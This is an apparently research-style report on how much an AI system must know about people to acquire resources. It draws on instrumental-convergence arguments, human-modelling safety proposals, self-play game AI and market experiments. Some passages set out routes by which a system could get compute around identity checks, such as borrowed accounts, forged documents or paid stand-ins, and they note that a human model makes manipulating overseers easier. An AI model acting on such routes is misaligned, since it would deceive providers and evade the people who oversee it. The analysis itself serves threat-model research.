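# How much knowledge of human society large-scale resource acquisition requires

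## The question, and what counts as knowledge of people

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, resource acquisition means gaining control over things that can serve many goals: computing power ("compute"), energy, materials, land and money. Since the 2000s, some researchers have worried that a capable AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to gather such things, and might do so at people's expense. But most resources have owners. Companies run the data centres that house compute, electricity comes through a grid with contracts and tariffs, and land titles are held in registries. Acquiring these resources usually means dealing with people, or at least with the markets, firms and laws they have set up. How much does a system have to know about people before it can acquire resources, and does the answer depend on whether it is making a small purchase or gaining control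 over a sizeable part of an economy?

An AI system with some money needs a thousand more hours on a rented processor to finish a long simulation. To make this small purchase, it may need to know nothing about people beyond a provider's address and price. Or it may have to sign an agreement, prove who it is, or persuade a suspicious clerk not to block the order.

The expectation that AI systems would seek resources without being told to goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), published in a conference volume the next year. It describes several "drives", tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show unless their designers counteract them, and acquiring resources is one. Omohundro's stock example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) spelled out the reasoning. The robot runs on computing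 hardware and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it will form subgoals of getting more hardware and money. A goal that covers only chess gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. Tutors are people, so even this example hints that acquiring and using resources may involve knowledge of people. A later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), reduces the argument to a conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources help, then get more resources.

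The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the observation into a general thesis, now called instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Acquiring resources is one such aim because, with mature technology, matter and free energy can go into almost any project. Even a system whose goal was to make exactly thirty-two paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made them properly, as long as it had no better use for those resources. Bostrom also named conditions under which the reasoning fails. An agent without technology that makes resources easy to acquire may gain too little to justify the effort, and rivals may already have secured whatever there is to get.

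Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's formulation combines: that some things would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will pursue them. Agents have several goals at once. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the thesis with formal results about agents that maximise expected utility, but finds that the thesis often cannot rank an agent's options without some knowledge of the agent's final goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that even randomly selected desires would tilt a rational agent toward choices that leave less to chance. On Tarsney's reading, though,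 Gallow does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals.

That dispute is about motive. The question here is whether a system that does seek resources, for whatever reason, including its owner's instructions, could get them. Instrumental convergence helps little with this because, as Bostrom stressed, it predicts that agents will pursue certain aims but leaves open which actions they will take to reach them. Omohundro did list some routes. He expected systems to take resources held by others "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", and to find new ways of using what is already there, such as solar and fusion energy. These routes differ greatly in how much they depend on understanding anyone. Manipulation hardly makes sense without some model of the victim, whereas designing a better solar cell involves no other party until the system needs someone to supply the silicon.

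In familiar accounts of how AI systems might gain power, the systems have human skills from the start. Typically, a system can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and there are hundreds of millions of copies of it. The copies earn money by trading and inventing things. They win human allies through persuasion, threats or honest bargains, and the allies rent servers and buy property for them. This scenario may well be sound, but its systems understand bankers, landlords and accomplices about as well as people do, so it doesn't show what a system without that understanding could do.

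Such systems are uncommon at the frontier today, since the leading language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. They matter because some researchers have proposed building them on purpose, for example as "STEM AI", which would learn only science, engineering and mathematics, or as a "behaviorist genie", which would avoid modelling minds.

These designs leave out what is usually called a human model. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term for any model that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval, or from the processes in the world that produce those expressions. The term also covers attempts to model or imitate other aspects of human thought and behaviour. The paper's example is a program that predicts with high accuracy whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome.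 The paper distinguishes such a model from people's actual preferences, meaning what they would want on reflection, because approval is only a proxy for those. Preferences matter less than the rest for questions about resources, so the working definition can be plainer. A human model is any part of a system that represents how people think, choose or react, whether a designer put it there or the system learned it.

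Kumar and Garrabrant gave several reasons for caution about human models, and the one that bears most directly on resources is manipulation. Breaking into secure systems, hiding activity from overseers and manipulating them outright are all "much easier", they wrote, with a good psychological model of people. Easier is a modest word. Three further claims go beyond it:

- The incapacity claim: a system without knowledge of people cannot acquire resources on a large scale.
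- The learning-first claim: such a system could do so only after learning about people, which takes time and which its overseers may notice.
- The inspection claim: a system that should not model people at all is easier to check than one that may model people but may not manipulate them.

Either the incapacity claim or the inspection claim could be false without the other being false. If a system with no model of humans somehow came to control a power station, the incapacity claim would be false. The inspection claim might still be true, because it concerns what overseers can detect inside a system, not what the system can obtain.

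### Six levels of knowledge

"Knowledge of people" is too broad to treat as a single quantity. A heating timer set to a family's working hours reflects some, and a hostage negotiator has a great deal. The scale below divides it into six levels. It is this report's own scale, and the works cited here don't use it.

| Level | What the system represents about people | An example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A solar panel mount that turns to follow the sun |
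| 1 | Unexplained obstacles | A robot vacuum cleaner that steers round a foot as it does round a chair leg |
| 2 | Regularities that people produce, such as prices | A home battery that charges when electricity gets cheap; gulls that follow a trawler |
| 3 | Rules and procedures | A tax program that completes a return and files it |
| 4 | How people will respond | An advertising system that predicts who will click; a dog that begs from the one family member who gives in |
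| 5 | What people believe and want | A chatbot that infers from a supplier's message that the supplier suspects fraud and would like some reassurance |

Saying that a battery knows something is shorthand for saying that it carries information about what people do and that this information guides its behaviour.

A task at level 2 can become a task at level 4 when the buyer's order is large enough to move the price. A buyer with a smaller order can read the price off a screen without thinking about the many people whose choices produced it. A home battery, for example, is too small to move the price of electricity. A battery the size of a power station does move it, so whoever controls that battery has to consider how other buyers and sellers will react, even though the price on the screen is the same.

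Levels 4 and 5 differ in how well the knowledge applies to new situations. The advertising system predicts clicks from past clicks and has no account of why anyone clicks, so it has little basis for predicting what people will do in a situation it has no record of. A system that represents beliefs and wants can work out a reaction it has never observed, for example that a supplier who fears fraud will probably accept payment in advance. I would not insist that this line is sharp, since a good enough predictor of responses may end up representing something like beliefs and wants.

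The levels are numbered by depth, but a system can have a higher level without the ones below it. For example, the tax program follows filing rules in detail but has no information about people as physical objects that a machine could collide with.

### A thousand hours, step by step

To buy its thousand hours, the system first has to find a seller. If its designer left it a list of providers, this step requires no knowledge of people. Otherwise the system has to search, which requires some grasp that certain parties provide machine time for money. Level 2 is enough for this, because a system with no concept of a sale could still learn that sending a certain message, together with a drop in its balance, leads to access to a processor, much as a rat learns what a lever does.

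Reading the price is also level 2. Suppose providers charge about two dollars an hour. The system multiplies, gets two thousand dollars, compares the listings and picks the cheapest. This doesn't require knowing who set the price or why, but without that knowledge the system is easy to cheat. If one listing offers the same processor for twenty cents, a system at level 2 can detect that the price is unusual, but it doesn't know that someone might be lying.

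Opening an account requires level 3. The provider asks for a name, a billing address, a means of payment and consent to its terms, and a program can supply all of these without knowing why the provider wants them. Following the terms is also a matter of procedure, though it is harder, because they are rules in ordinary language about what customers may do with the machines, and a customer who breaks them may lose the account.

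The provider then checks identity by asking for a passport, a company registration number, or a live video of the account holder. More knowledge does not directly solve this, since a system may understand perfectly what the check is for and still have no passport. It can use the account of an owner who has already passed. Otherwise, it can forge a document or pay someone to stand in, but then knowing the procedure is not enough. It also needs a good guess about what the checker will accept or what the stand-in will do for the money, which takes at least level 4 knowledge.

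If all goes smoothly, the purchase ends there, and a system with a borrowed identity has needed no more than level 3. If the provider refuses the order, what the system needs to know depends on the reason. If an automatic limit blocked the order, the system can treat the refusal as an obstacle, as the vacuum cleaner treats a chair leg, and try the next provider. If the form lacked a tax number, the system can supply one. If a member of staff found the order odd, the system has to work out what would reassure that person, which takes knowledge at level 4 or 5. A system buying a thousand hours in a market with many providers can often go elsewhere instead, but one that needs a large share of everything the providers have cannot.

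### Knowledge held, knowledge built in, and standing

The purchase involves three things that people tend to conflate when arguing about AI systems: knowledge the system holds, knowledge that someone or something built into it, and standing.

A system holds knowledge when it can put the information to more than one use, for example to predict, to plan, and to correct a failed plan. Built-in knowledge shows only in how well the system's behaviour fits its surroundings. The list of providers is built-in knowledge, because whoever wrote it knew who sells computing time and the system only works through the entries. Similarly, a battery on a timer charges at two in the morning because its designer knew that most people are asleep then. Natural selection can produce this kind of fit without a designer. Some orchids get bees to carry their pollen without holding any knowledge of bees, because their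 flowers look and smell like a female bee and males try to mate with them.

The difference shows when circumstances change. If households began to run their appliances at night, the timer would still charge the battery at two in the morning, whereas a system that knew the underlying fact could find a better hour. Tools like the timer are a problem for the incapacity claim, because developers who keep information about people out of a system's training data limit what the system knows but don't remove what other designers have built into its tools. For example, if the system has a purchasing tool that accepts a quantity and returns machine time, the tool's makers have already dealt with the prices and procedures.

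Bostrom noted that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. A system that can pay a broker or a lawyer might therefore acquire substantial resources while knowing very little itself. But someone has to judge whether the broker is honest, and that judgement also counts as knowledge of people.

Standing means that others accept a party as one that may own things, sign contracts, borrow or hold an account. It doesn't require knowledge. In most legal systems, a newborn baby can inherit a house and a dormant company can own one. Conversely, a system might know banking law well and still fail to open an account because no bank will take it as a customer. Ignorance and lack of standing can both make a purchase fail, but they have different remedies. An ignorant system has to learn, while a system without standing needs a person or a company to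 act for it, or a change in the rules. So an AI system's failure to acquire resources is poor evidence for the incapacity claim until one has checked whether the system lacked knowledge or standing.

Standing depends in part on trust. Bostrom remarks that an agent may miss out on good deals because its partners cannot rely on it to keep its side, and that it could then have a reason to make keeping its commitments one of its final goals and to let others verify the change. To do this, the agent would have to understand that its partners doubt it, which again puts it at level 5.

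### Implicit human models

Kumar and Garrabrant themselves thought it would be difficult for a system to avoid knowledge of people altogether. Designing a city's transit system clearly involves such knowledge, since the system exists to carry people and the task is hard to specify without them. They observed that even tasks that seem to have nothing to do with people reveal a little about whoever set them. A collection of puzzles, for example, contains information about its makers, especially if they tuned the puzzles to encode problems that people care about. How much a system learns about people also depends on its training material. Kumar and Garrabrant expected a system that learns in a virtual world generated by an algorithm to be much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from text and video made by people.

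Readers of the post went much further, arguing that practically every useful concept is implicitly human, except possibly those in quantum field theory. For example, a measure meant to limit an AI system's side effects without mentioning people must still treat some states of the world as equivalent, ignoring details such as the exact position of every air molecule. It can safely ignore only what people don't care about, so the choice of what to ignore depends on human judgement.

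The reply to this is that the observation is correct but not very damaging. The purpose of leaving out human models is to avoid particular hazards, such as a system that deceives its operators, and independence from people has no value in itself. A definition of "human-independent" that admits only fundamental physics is therefore too strict for that purpose.

The reply seems right for resource acquisition, where the hazard is a system that can get people to part with things. A system could infer something about the people who devised a temperature scale from the fact that it puts zero at the freezing point of water, but nothing that would help it deal with a loan officer. Such traces belong at level 2, if they count as knowledge of people at all. But technical material also contains commercial information. Public code repositories include payment routines and licence terms, and engineering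 handbooks include costs and procurement standards. A system that learned only from those could plausibly reach level 3 without anyone intending it. The inspection claim also faces a further worry. If developers press hard to reduce the total amount of human modelling, what remains may be mostly implicit, and overseers will find that harder to recognise.

It is more useful to ask how much a system models people than whether it does. The amount depends mainly on the task. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins needs almost no information about people, while one that sells things needs a lot, however its developers train it. The source of the training feedback matters less, though it does matter for technical work. If people grade only the results of a physics system, it learns little about them. If they also grade the steps of its reasoning, it picks up their habits of thought, and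 the share of its information that comes from people may grow several times over. The same grading would add hardly anything to the sales program, which already needs a detailed picture of its customers.

By this measure, the original simulation requires no model of people. Running it and also obtaining the computing time is a different task, because it involves a seller. Developers can keep the two tasks separate by buying the thousand hours themselves. This works as long as the system has no use for more hours than they will buy, since a shortage would give it a reason to study the sellers.

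## What games show: beating people and cooperating with them

Some AI agents already trade for real money, but most run on language models and so know a great deal about people. Games make it easier to isolate the effect of that knowledge. Researchers can train one system on records of human play and another by self-play, in which it plays with or against copies of itself without data from people, then test both with the same partners or opponents. Self-play has produced systems that beat the best human players, but also systems that repeatedly collide with their human partners in a simulated kitchen.

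### Matching pennies

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side wins, the other loses. Matching pennies is about the simplest example. Two players each put down a coin at the same moment, showing heads or tails. The first player wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses a penny to the second if they differ.

Suppose a system plays as the first player and shows heads with probability p. On average, it wins p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 pennies a round against an opponent who shows heads and 1 − 2p against one who shows tails. These averages are negatives of each other, so unless both are zero, the opponent can make the system lose on average. At p = 0.7, an opponent who always shows tails wins an average of 0.4 pennies a round. If p is one half, both averages are zero, so the system breaks even on average against a child, a professional gambler or a program built to beat it, without knowing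 which it is playing.

The general form of this calculation is

v = max over x of ( min over y of u(x, y) )

where x is a strategy for the system, including the probabilities with which it mixes its moves, y is a strategy for the opponent, and u(x, y) is what the system wins on average when the two meet. For each of its own strategies, the system finds the worst that any opponent could do to it, and then it picks the strategy whose worst case is best. The result, v, is the value of the game, which is zero for matching pennies. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, an opponent who does the same calculation can hold the system to exactly v. This is the minimax theorem, and the guarantee that comes with it needs no model of the opponent. The opponent enters the formula only as a list of possible moves, and it doesn't matter which of them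 a person would be likely to choose, or why.

The cautious strategy that gives this guarantee can miss winnings, though. If an opponent shows heads 70% of the time, a player who notices can win an average of 0.4 pennies a round by always showing heads, while the system that tosses its coin fairly still only breaks even. Knowledge of people would therefore help even here, but the system doesn't need it to avoid losing on average. In more complicated games the cautious strategy often wins anyway, because, as Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), opponents make mistakes that cost them money even when nobody is trying to exploit them. They add that a player who does try to exploit an opponent's habits usually becomes exploitable too, since the opponent can change those habits at any time.

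### Chess, and Diplomacy with two players

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of chess. It began by moving at random and used the results of its own games to adjust a neural network that estimates which moves are promising and how a position will end. After four hours of training it overtook Stockfish, a champion program that relied on features worked out by human grandmasters. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. During training AlphaZero also found each of the twelve most popular human openings on its own, which suggests that those openings depend more on the rules of chess than on the psychology of chess players.

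Diplomacy, a board game about war in Europe, is harder for a program than chess because all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and one player may have more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a turn. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, used self-play to train an agent called DORA for the "no-press" version, which bans messages between players. They started with a two-player variant, France against Austria, which the minimax guarantee covers. They let several of the variant's top players practise against DORA as often as they liked before the games that counted. DORA scored 87% over 26 games, or 78% after correcting for luck.

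However, the guarantee holds only for an exact solution, and DORA's is approximate. To test how much this mattered, Bakhtin and colleagues froze DORA and trained a second program solely to beat it, starting from DORA's own networks. The second program won up to 90.5% of its games. So a system with no model of its opponents can be better than every person it meets and still lose badly to an opponent trained against it.

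### Six-player poker

With more than two players, the guarantee no longer applies even in a zero-sum game. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which several players simultaneously choose spots on a ring, each trying to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing around the ring is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by moving alone. But there are infinitely many even spacings, and if each player chooses a spot from a different one, the players will probably end up unevenly spaced. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, because equilibrium strategies chosen separately always form an equilibrium when played together.

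Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned by self-play, starting from random play. After each practice hand, it reviewed one player's decisions, worked out how much better or worse the alternatives would have done, and made the better ones more likely. Training took eight days on a single 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. During real games, Pluribus also searches for a finer strategy for the current hand, but it does not adjust to the tendencies of the people it is playing.

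According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Sandholm worked, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time. Each had won more than a million dollars at poker. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* puts the number of professionals at 15. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* gives the winning margin as 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. If it is $100, the margin is $4.80 a hand, a very high rate among professionals. The standard error was 25 thousandths, so the result is good evidence that Pluribus had an edge but only a rough measure of its size. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, and they also lost.

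So the guarantee is sufficient for success without human data, but not necessary. Brown and Sandholm offer no theorem to explain the result, and say they judged the program simply by whether it beat people. The program probably succeeded partly because poker gives players few chances to help each other and the rules forbid collusion, so it had little need to know how people offer help.

### Eight ways to meet

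In a cooperative game, two players each pick one of k conventions, such as which side of a corridor to walk on or which of several cafés to meet in. Both get a point if their picks match and nothing otherwise. If all k are equally likely and a player knows nothing about the other, the chance of a match is 1/k. The minimax strategy, choosing at random, guarantees this chance against any partner, but with eight cafés the players would still miss each other seven times out of eight.

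The player lacks log2 k bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the remaining possibilities. With eight cafés, three answers make a meeting certain, and one answer raises the chance from one in eight to one in four. The chance of succeeding by luck falls quickly as a joint task involves more such choices. Two players who must agree on ten separate either-or conventions will match on all ten by luck about once in a thousand attempts, while ten bits of information would guarantee a match.

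Those bits need not include any insight into people. A driver who knows that traffic keeps left can coordinate with other drivers without a theory of what they want. A player can also get the information by trial and error. If the other person always goes to the same café, a player who tries the eight cafés in turn will fail three and a half times on average before finding the right one.

People also make mistakes, and *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why failing to plan for them does much more harm in cooperation than in competition. In its competitive example, a program that plans for a perfect opponent expects to earn 3 points and earns 7 when the person blunders. In its cooperative example, a program that plans for a perfect partner aims for a joint reward of 8 but gets 1, the worst possible result, when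 the person blunders.

### Seven-player Diplomacy

Full Diplomacy has seven players. Their scores always add up to the same total, so the game as a whole is zero-sum, but any two players can both gain by attacking a third. The game between those two is then general-sum, meaning they can gain or lose together. To gain, they have to coordinate their orders. For example, a unit can support a neighbour's attack, but the support counts only if it names the exact attack the neighbour makes. Without messages, each player has to guess what the other will do.

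Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA from scratch for this version. They trained another agent with a closely related method, starting from networks trained on human games. To test an agent, they played one copy of it against six copies of another, so an agent as good as its opponents would score one seventh, or 14.3%. The main opponent was SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games.

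| One player | Six copies of | Average score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Agent started from human games | 0.5% |
| Agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Agent started from human games | 2.2% |
| DORA | A second training run of DORA | 7.5% |
| The second run | DORA | 3.2% |

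Among human-like players, the agent that started from human games scored more than three times as much as DORA. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the human-started agent did best when the researchers kept drawing its candidate moves from the original human-like network and stopped training early. Its better results under those conditions may be a sign that longer self-play would have moved it away from human habits.

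The last two rows show that DORA's trouble was not specific to humanlike players. Two DORA agents trained in the same way, differing only in the random numbers used at the start, each did badly when playing among copies of the other. Each run had settled on its own conventions, and a newcomer didn't know which ones the other players were using. Skill can make up for some of that missing information. Against six copies of DipNet, an older and weaker program trained on human games, DORA scored 22.8%, well above an equal share of about 14%. All these opponents were programs, so the results show how DORA fares among players who resemble people, and only indirectly how it would fare among people.

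Later Diplomacy agents used human data throughout training. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes an agent that starts from an imitation of human players. During self-play, a randomly drawn number sets how closely the agent must follow that imitation. When the number is high, the agent plays much as a person would, and when it is low, the agent is freer to choose whatever scores best. Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, plays the full game with written negotiation and depends on human data for its messages as well as its moves.

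### Two cooks in a kitchen

Diplomacy is still partly about conquest, but the task in Carroll and colleagues' experiments is purely cooperative. In their simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, dish it up and serve it, and both receive the same reward. The kitchens are small and awkward, so the cooks have to stay out of each other's way and divide up the work.

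The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a simple program to imitate them. They then trained an agent to cook well alongside this imitation and, for comparison, trained other agents by self-play or among a population of agents. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. This took very little data, and the imitation predicted real people poorly in some of the kitchens.

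The self-play agents went wrong much as the café example would suggest. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually expected cooks to move in only one direction for any given part of the job. People had no such preference, so the two cooks kept colliding until the person gave way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people's willingness to adapt is why the self-play agents did less badly with real partners than in simulation. A person who wants the soup served will learn a clumsy partner's habits and work around them, so the partner needs less knowledge of people.

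Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The imitation program behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so perhaps it helped by exposing its partner to more varied situations, not by resembling people. They thought this unlikely, but allowed that an agent trained in a wide enough range of situations, such as arbitrary kitchens, might recover most of what self-play had lost. Much of the research since then has in effect tested that idea.

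### Varied partners instead of people

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that each would settle on its own conventions, and kept three versions of each, from the beginning, middle and end of training. They then trained another agent to cook well with all 96. In one-minute games with 114 people, it served more soups than the self-play agent and more than an agent trained with an imitation of human players. The participants also preferred it as a partner.

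When the researchers left out the unskilled partners, which were the early and middle versions, the number of soups served with a simulated human partner fell from 10.6 a game to 4.7. This may be because people in these games spend much of their time standing still, as untrained agents do but expert agents don't. An agent trained only with experts has had no practice working around a partner who stops moving.

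This is limited evidence that a system can do without knowledge of people. The agent learned from no human games, but its designers built in some of that knowledge. They knew that human cooks differ in skill and habits, and chose its training partners accordingly. Strouse and colleagues also used human data indirectly, because one of the simulated partners they used to decide which agents to test with people had learned from human play. The method is better described as replacing detailed records of people with a few general facts about them.

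A limit of their method that matters more for trade is that everyone in the game has to want the same known thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen that stocks tomatoes as well as onions. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so agents trained for the reward alone all make onion soup. If a person dislikes onions and starts collecting tomatoes, the agent trained by Strouse's method spoils the person's soup, because none of its practice partners, even the clumsy ones, ever wanted tomatoes. Varying the random numbers at the start of training only produces partners that reach the same goal by different routes.

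Conventions differ even among people who pursue the same goal. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the convention learned through pure self-play suits only about half of the situations in which a partner's convention matters. Their own agent learned a deliberately varied set of conventions and was the only agent they tested that scored above the average for people playing with an expert human partner.

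### Unfamiliar partners since 2025

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) followed up the suggestion about arbitrary kitchens in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They trained a single agent by self-play across many generated kitchens. It cooperated with people it had never met in kitchens it had never seen, contrary to the common view that self-play cannot produce good partners. If Carroll and colleagues guessed correctly, the method succeeds because a private habit that works in one kitchen fails in the next, so training leaves mostly general habits, which people are more likely to share.

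But varied surroundings don't remove every private convention. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task similar to the café game with k = 2. Two players on a grid earn a reward only if both stop at the same one of two goals. When the partner and the goal positions were both new, an agent trained by Jha's method scored about half as much as one trained with varied partners in varied settings. In Overcooked tests with 73 people in two kitchens, the method that varied both partners and settings also did best of six.

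Part of the agent's training was to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on what the other cook does. Zhang and colleagues found that it predicted people's movements better than chance, although it had trained only with programs. Its internal estimate of a partner's skill also loosely matched how experienced people said they were, and it planned accordingly. With a skilled partner, it put an onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to fill the rest, while with a weaker one it made sure that at least one pot got finished. The agent thus acquired rudimentary knowledge of how people will respond, level 4 on the scale, without any data from people.

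Other recent methods differ mainly in where they get the missing information. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, argue that training with varied partners often doesn't prepare an agent well for strangers. They instead block off parts of the game during training to force the agent into less convenient situations. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) identifies its partner's type during play and switches strategy to match. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, do something similar when the partner is out of sight some of the time. All three methods did well with human partners. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, get the information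 from the scene. They train agents to align their visual attention on objects that stand out, reasoning that a stranger will notice the same ones. Similarly, two people who lose each other in a town with eight cafés and one clock tower might both go to the clock tower.

### From games to resources

Taking a resource from an owner who wants to keep it resembles matching pennies, because the taker gains what the owner loses and doesn't need the owner's agreement. For this kind of taking, the results from chess, poker and two-player Diplomacy count against the incapacity claim, since systems trained without human data beat people at these games, where the players' interests are also directly opposed.

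But those systems knew every move their opponents could make. Suppose the second player in matching pennies has a third option, calling a referee who takes a penny from the first player whatever the coins show. The value of the game to the first player falls from zero to −1. A system that knows about the referee will decline to play if it can, while a system that doesn't will still calculate a value of zero and lose every round in which its opponent calls the referee. The owner of a data centre can call the police, sue, change the passwords or pull out the plug, and the taker has no complete list of such moves. To learn them, it would have to learn at least some of the rules and procedures that people have set up. The guarantee also covers only the value of the game, which may be very poor for a lone intruder facing an owner with lawyers and a power switch.

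Trading is closer to the kitchen game, because both sides gain from a deal and neither gains without the other. It isn't purely cooperative, since a buyer and a seller who both want the sale still disagree about the price. To trade at all, they have to use the same language, currency and form of contract, and agree on what counts as delivery. Many of these conventions are public and would take fairly few bits to specify. Learning what the other side wants is harder. This corresponds to the tomato soup, and practice with varied partners won't reveal it if they all want the same thing.

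A system built for trade would also lack a good place to practise. Each of Zhang's agents trained on three billion steps of play, equivalent to fifteen million games of the length the human participants played. That is feasible because a computer can run thousands of simulations of a small kitchen in parallel. There is no comparable simulator of lenders, landlords and electricity companies, and writing one would take a great deal of knowledge about people.

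In one respect, though, the kitchen experiments probably make trading look harder than it is. The two cooks could not speak or leave each other notes, and the people could help only by getting out of the way. A supplier who wants customers can help them far more, usually before they arrive, by publishing a catalogue with prices, an order form and delivery times.

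## Buying at a posted price

A buyer can act on a price without knowing anything about the events behind it. The economist Friedrich Hayek used this fact to argue against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He pointed out that the facts an economy depends on are scattered among a great many people, each of whom knows a few of them, and that no planning office could collect them all. In a market nobody has to, because people who know something buy or sell accordingly, their orders move the price, and everyone else adjusts to it.

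In Hayek's example, somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, or one source of supply disappears. Either way, tin becomes more expensive, and a factory that makes cans will use thinner plate or switch to another material. Its managers respond correctly without learning which event happened, or where. Rising demand for the substitute then raises its price too, so people who have never thought about tin also adjust. Hayek compared a producer who follows prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

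An AI system that rents processors can be in the same position as the can factory. If a film studio with a deadline books several thousand machines, the hourly price rises, and the system postpones its simulation until next week. This leaves more machines for the studio, even though the system has no representation of studios or deadlines. Level 2 knowledge on the scale is enough to rent processors this way.

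But the price reflects the tin shortage only because some traders know about it directly and act on it. If every trader only watched prices, the prices would contain no new information. Hayek also valued people who earn their living from facts that are not yet in the price, such as the shipper who fills half-empty cargo ships, and he called "knowledge of people" a valuable asset in any walk of life. So his argument shows how little a buyer needs to know, but it doesn't settle how much someone needs to know to make money.

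He added that prices do this less well when they are rigid, though other contract terms may then change instead. In a processor shortage, for example, a provider might keep its list price but introduce a waiting list or a one-year minimum contract. A system that reads only the price would not detect the shortage until its order failed. To detect it earlier, the system would have to read the terms, which takes level 3.

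### One line of code

A simple trading program offers evidence on how little traders can know before a market stops working. In the late 1980s, the accounting scholar Shyam Sunder taught a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. His students traded an unnamed good by keyboard, then wrote programs to trade for them. According to Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, the students wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and his colleague Dan Gode wrote one that was a single line long. As a seller, the program asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and as a buyer, it bid a random price between zero and the unit's value to it. It had no memory and did not try to maximise anything.

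Gode and Sunder then ran a double auction with twelve copies of this program, six buying and six selling. In a double auction, buyers can post bids and sellers can post asks at any time, and a trade takes place when a bid and an ask meet. Prices fluctuated more than they had among the students but ended up near the $82 to $86 range where supply and demand crossed.

If a unit is worth $100 to a buyer and costs a seller $60, a trade between them creates a gain of $40, however they split it. A market's allocative efficiency is the share of all such possible gains that its traders realise. The more surprising result was that it was about 99% for both the students and the random programs. Gode and Sunder suspected a software fault and spent months looking for it, but none of the many faults they found changed the result.

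They published the experiment in 1993 and called the programs "zero-intelligence" traders. According to Ladley's 2012 review, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, they compared business students with two kinds of random program under five different patterns of supply and demand. One kind could not trade at a loss, while the other could bid any price from 1 to 200, even at a loss. The students and the programs that could not trade at a loss both came close to 99%. The other programs managed no more than about 90%, and their prices never settled.

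Part of the explanation is that the auction's rules make up for what the traders lack. Suppose a seller has one machine-hour to sell, which costs the seller nothing. One buyer would get $100 of use from it, and each of many other buyers would get $50. Each buyer bids a random amount up to their own value, and the highest bid wins. One of the $50 buyers will bid very nearly $50, so the first buyer wins only by bidding more than that, which happens half the time. The hour therefore creates $100 of value half the time and $50 otherwise, an average of 75% of the maximum.

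More generally, if the crowd's value is a fraction b of the first buyer's, the first buyer wins with probability 1 − b, and otherwise the market realises only b of the possible gain:

expected efficiency = (1 − b) × 1 + b × b = 1 − b + b²

Efficiency is lowest at b = ½, at the same 75%. If the crowd values the hour at 90% of what the first buyer does, the wrong buyer usually gets it, but little value is lost, so efficiency is 91%. If the crowd values it at 10%, a mistake loses most of the value but is rare, and efficiency is again 91%. Sunder gives a worst case of 75% for a market where bids are binding and the highest bid has priority, and 81% when sellers may name prices too. Without any price system the worst case is zero. Repetition also matters because a random bid may fall below a random ask, and with only one round Sunder's figure is 50%. Efficiency also falls when traders hold stocks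 between several linked markets, which could be a problem for a buyer that needs chips, power and cooling at the same time.

### What the critics found

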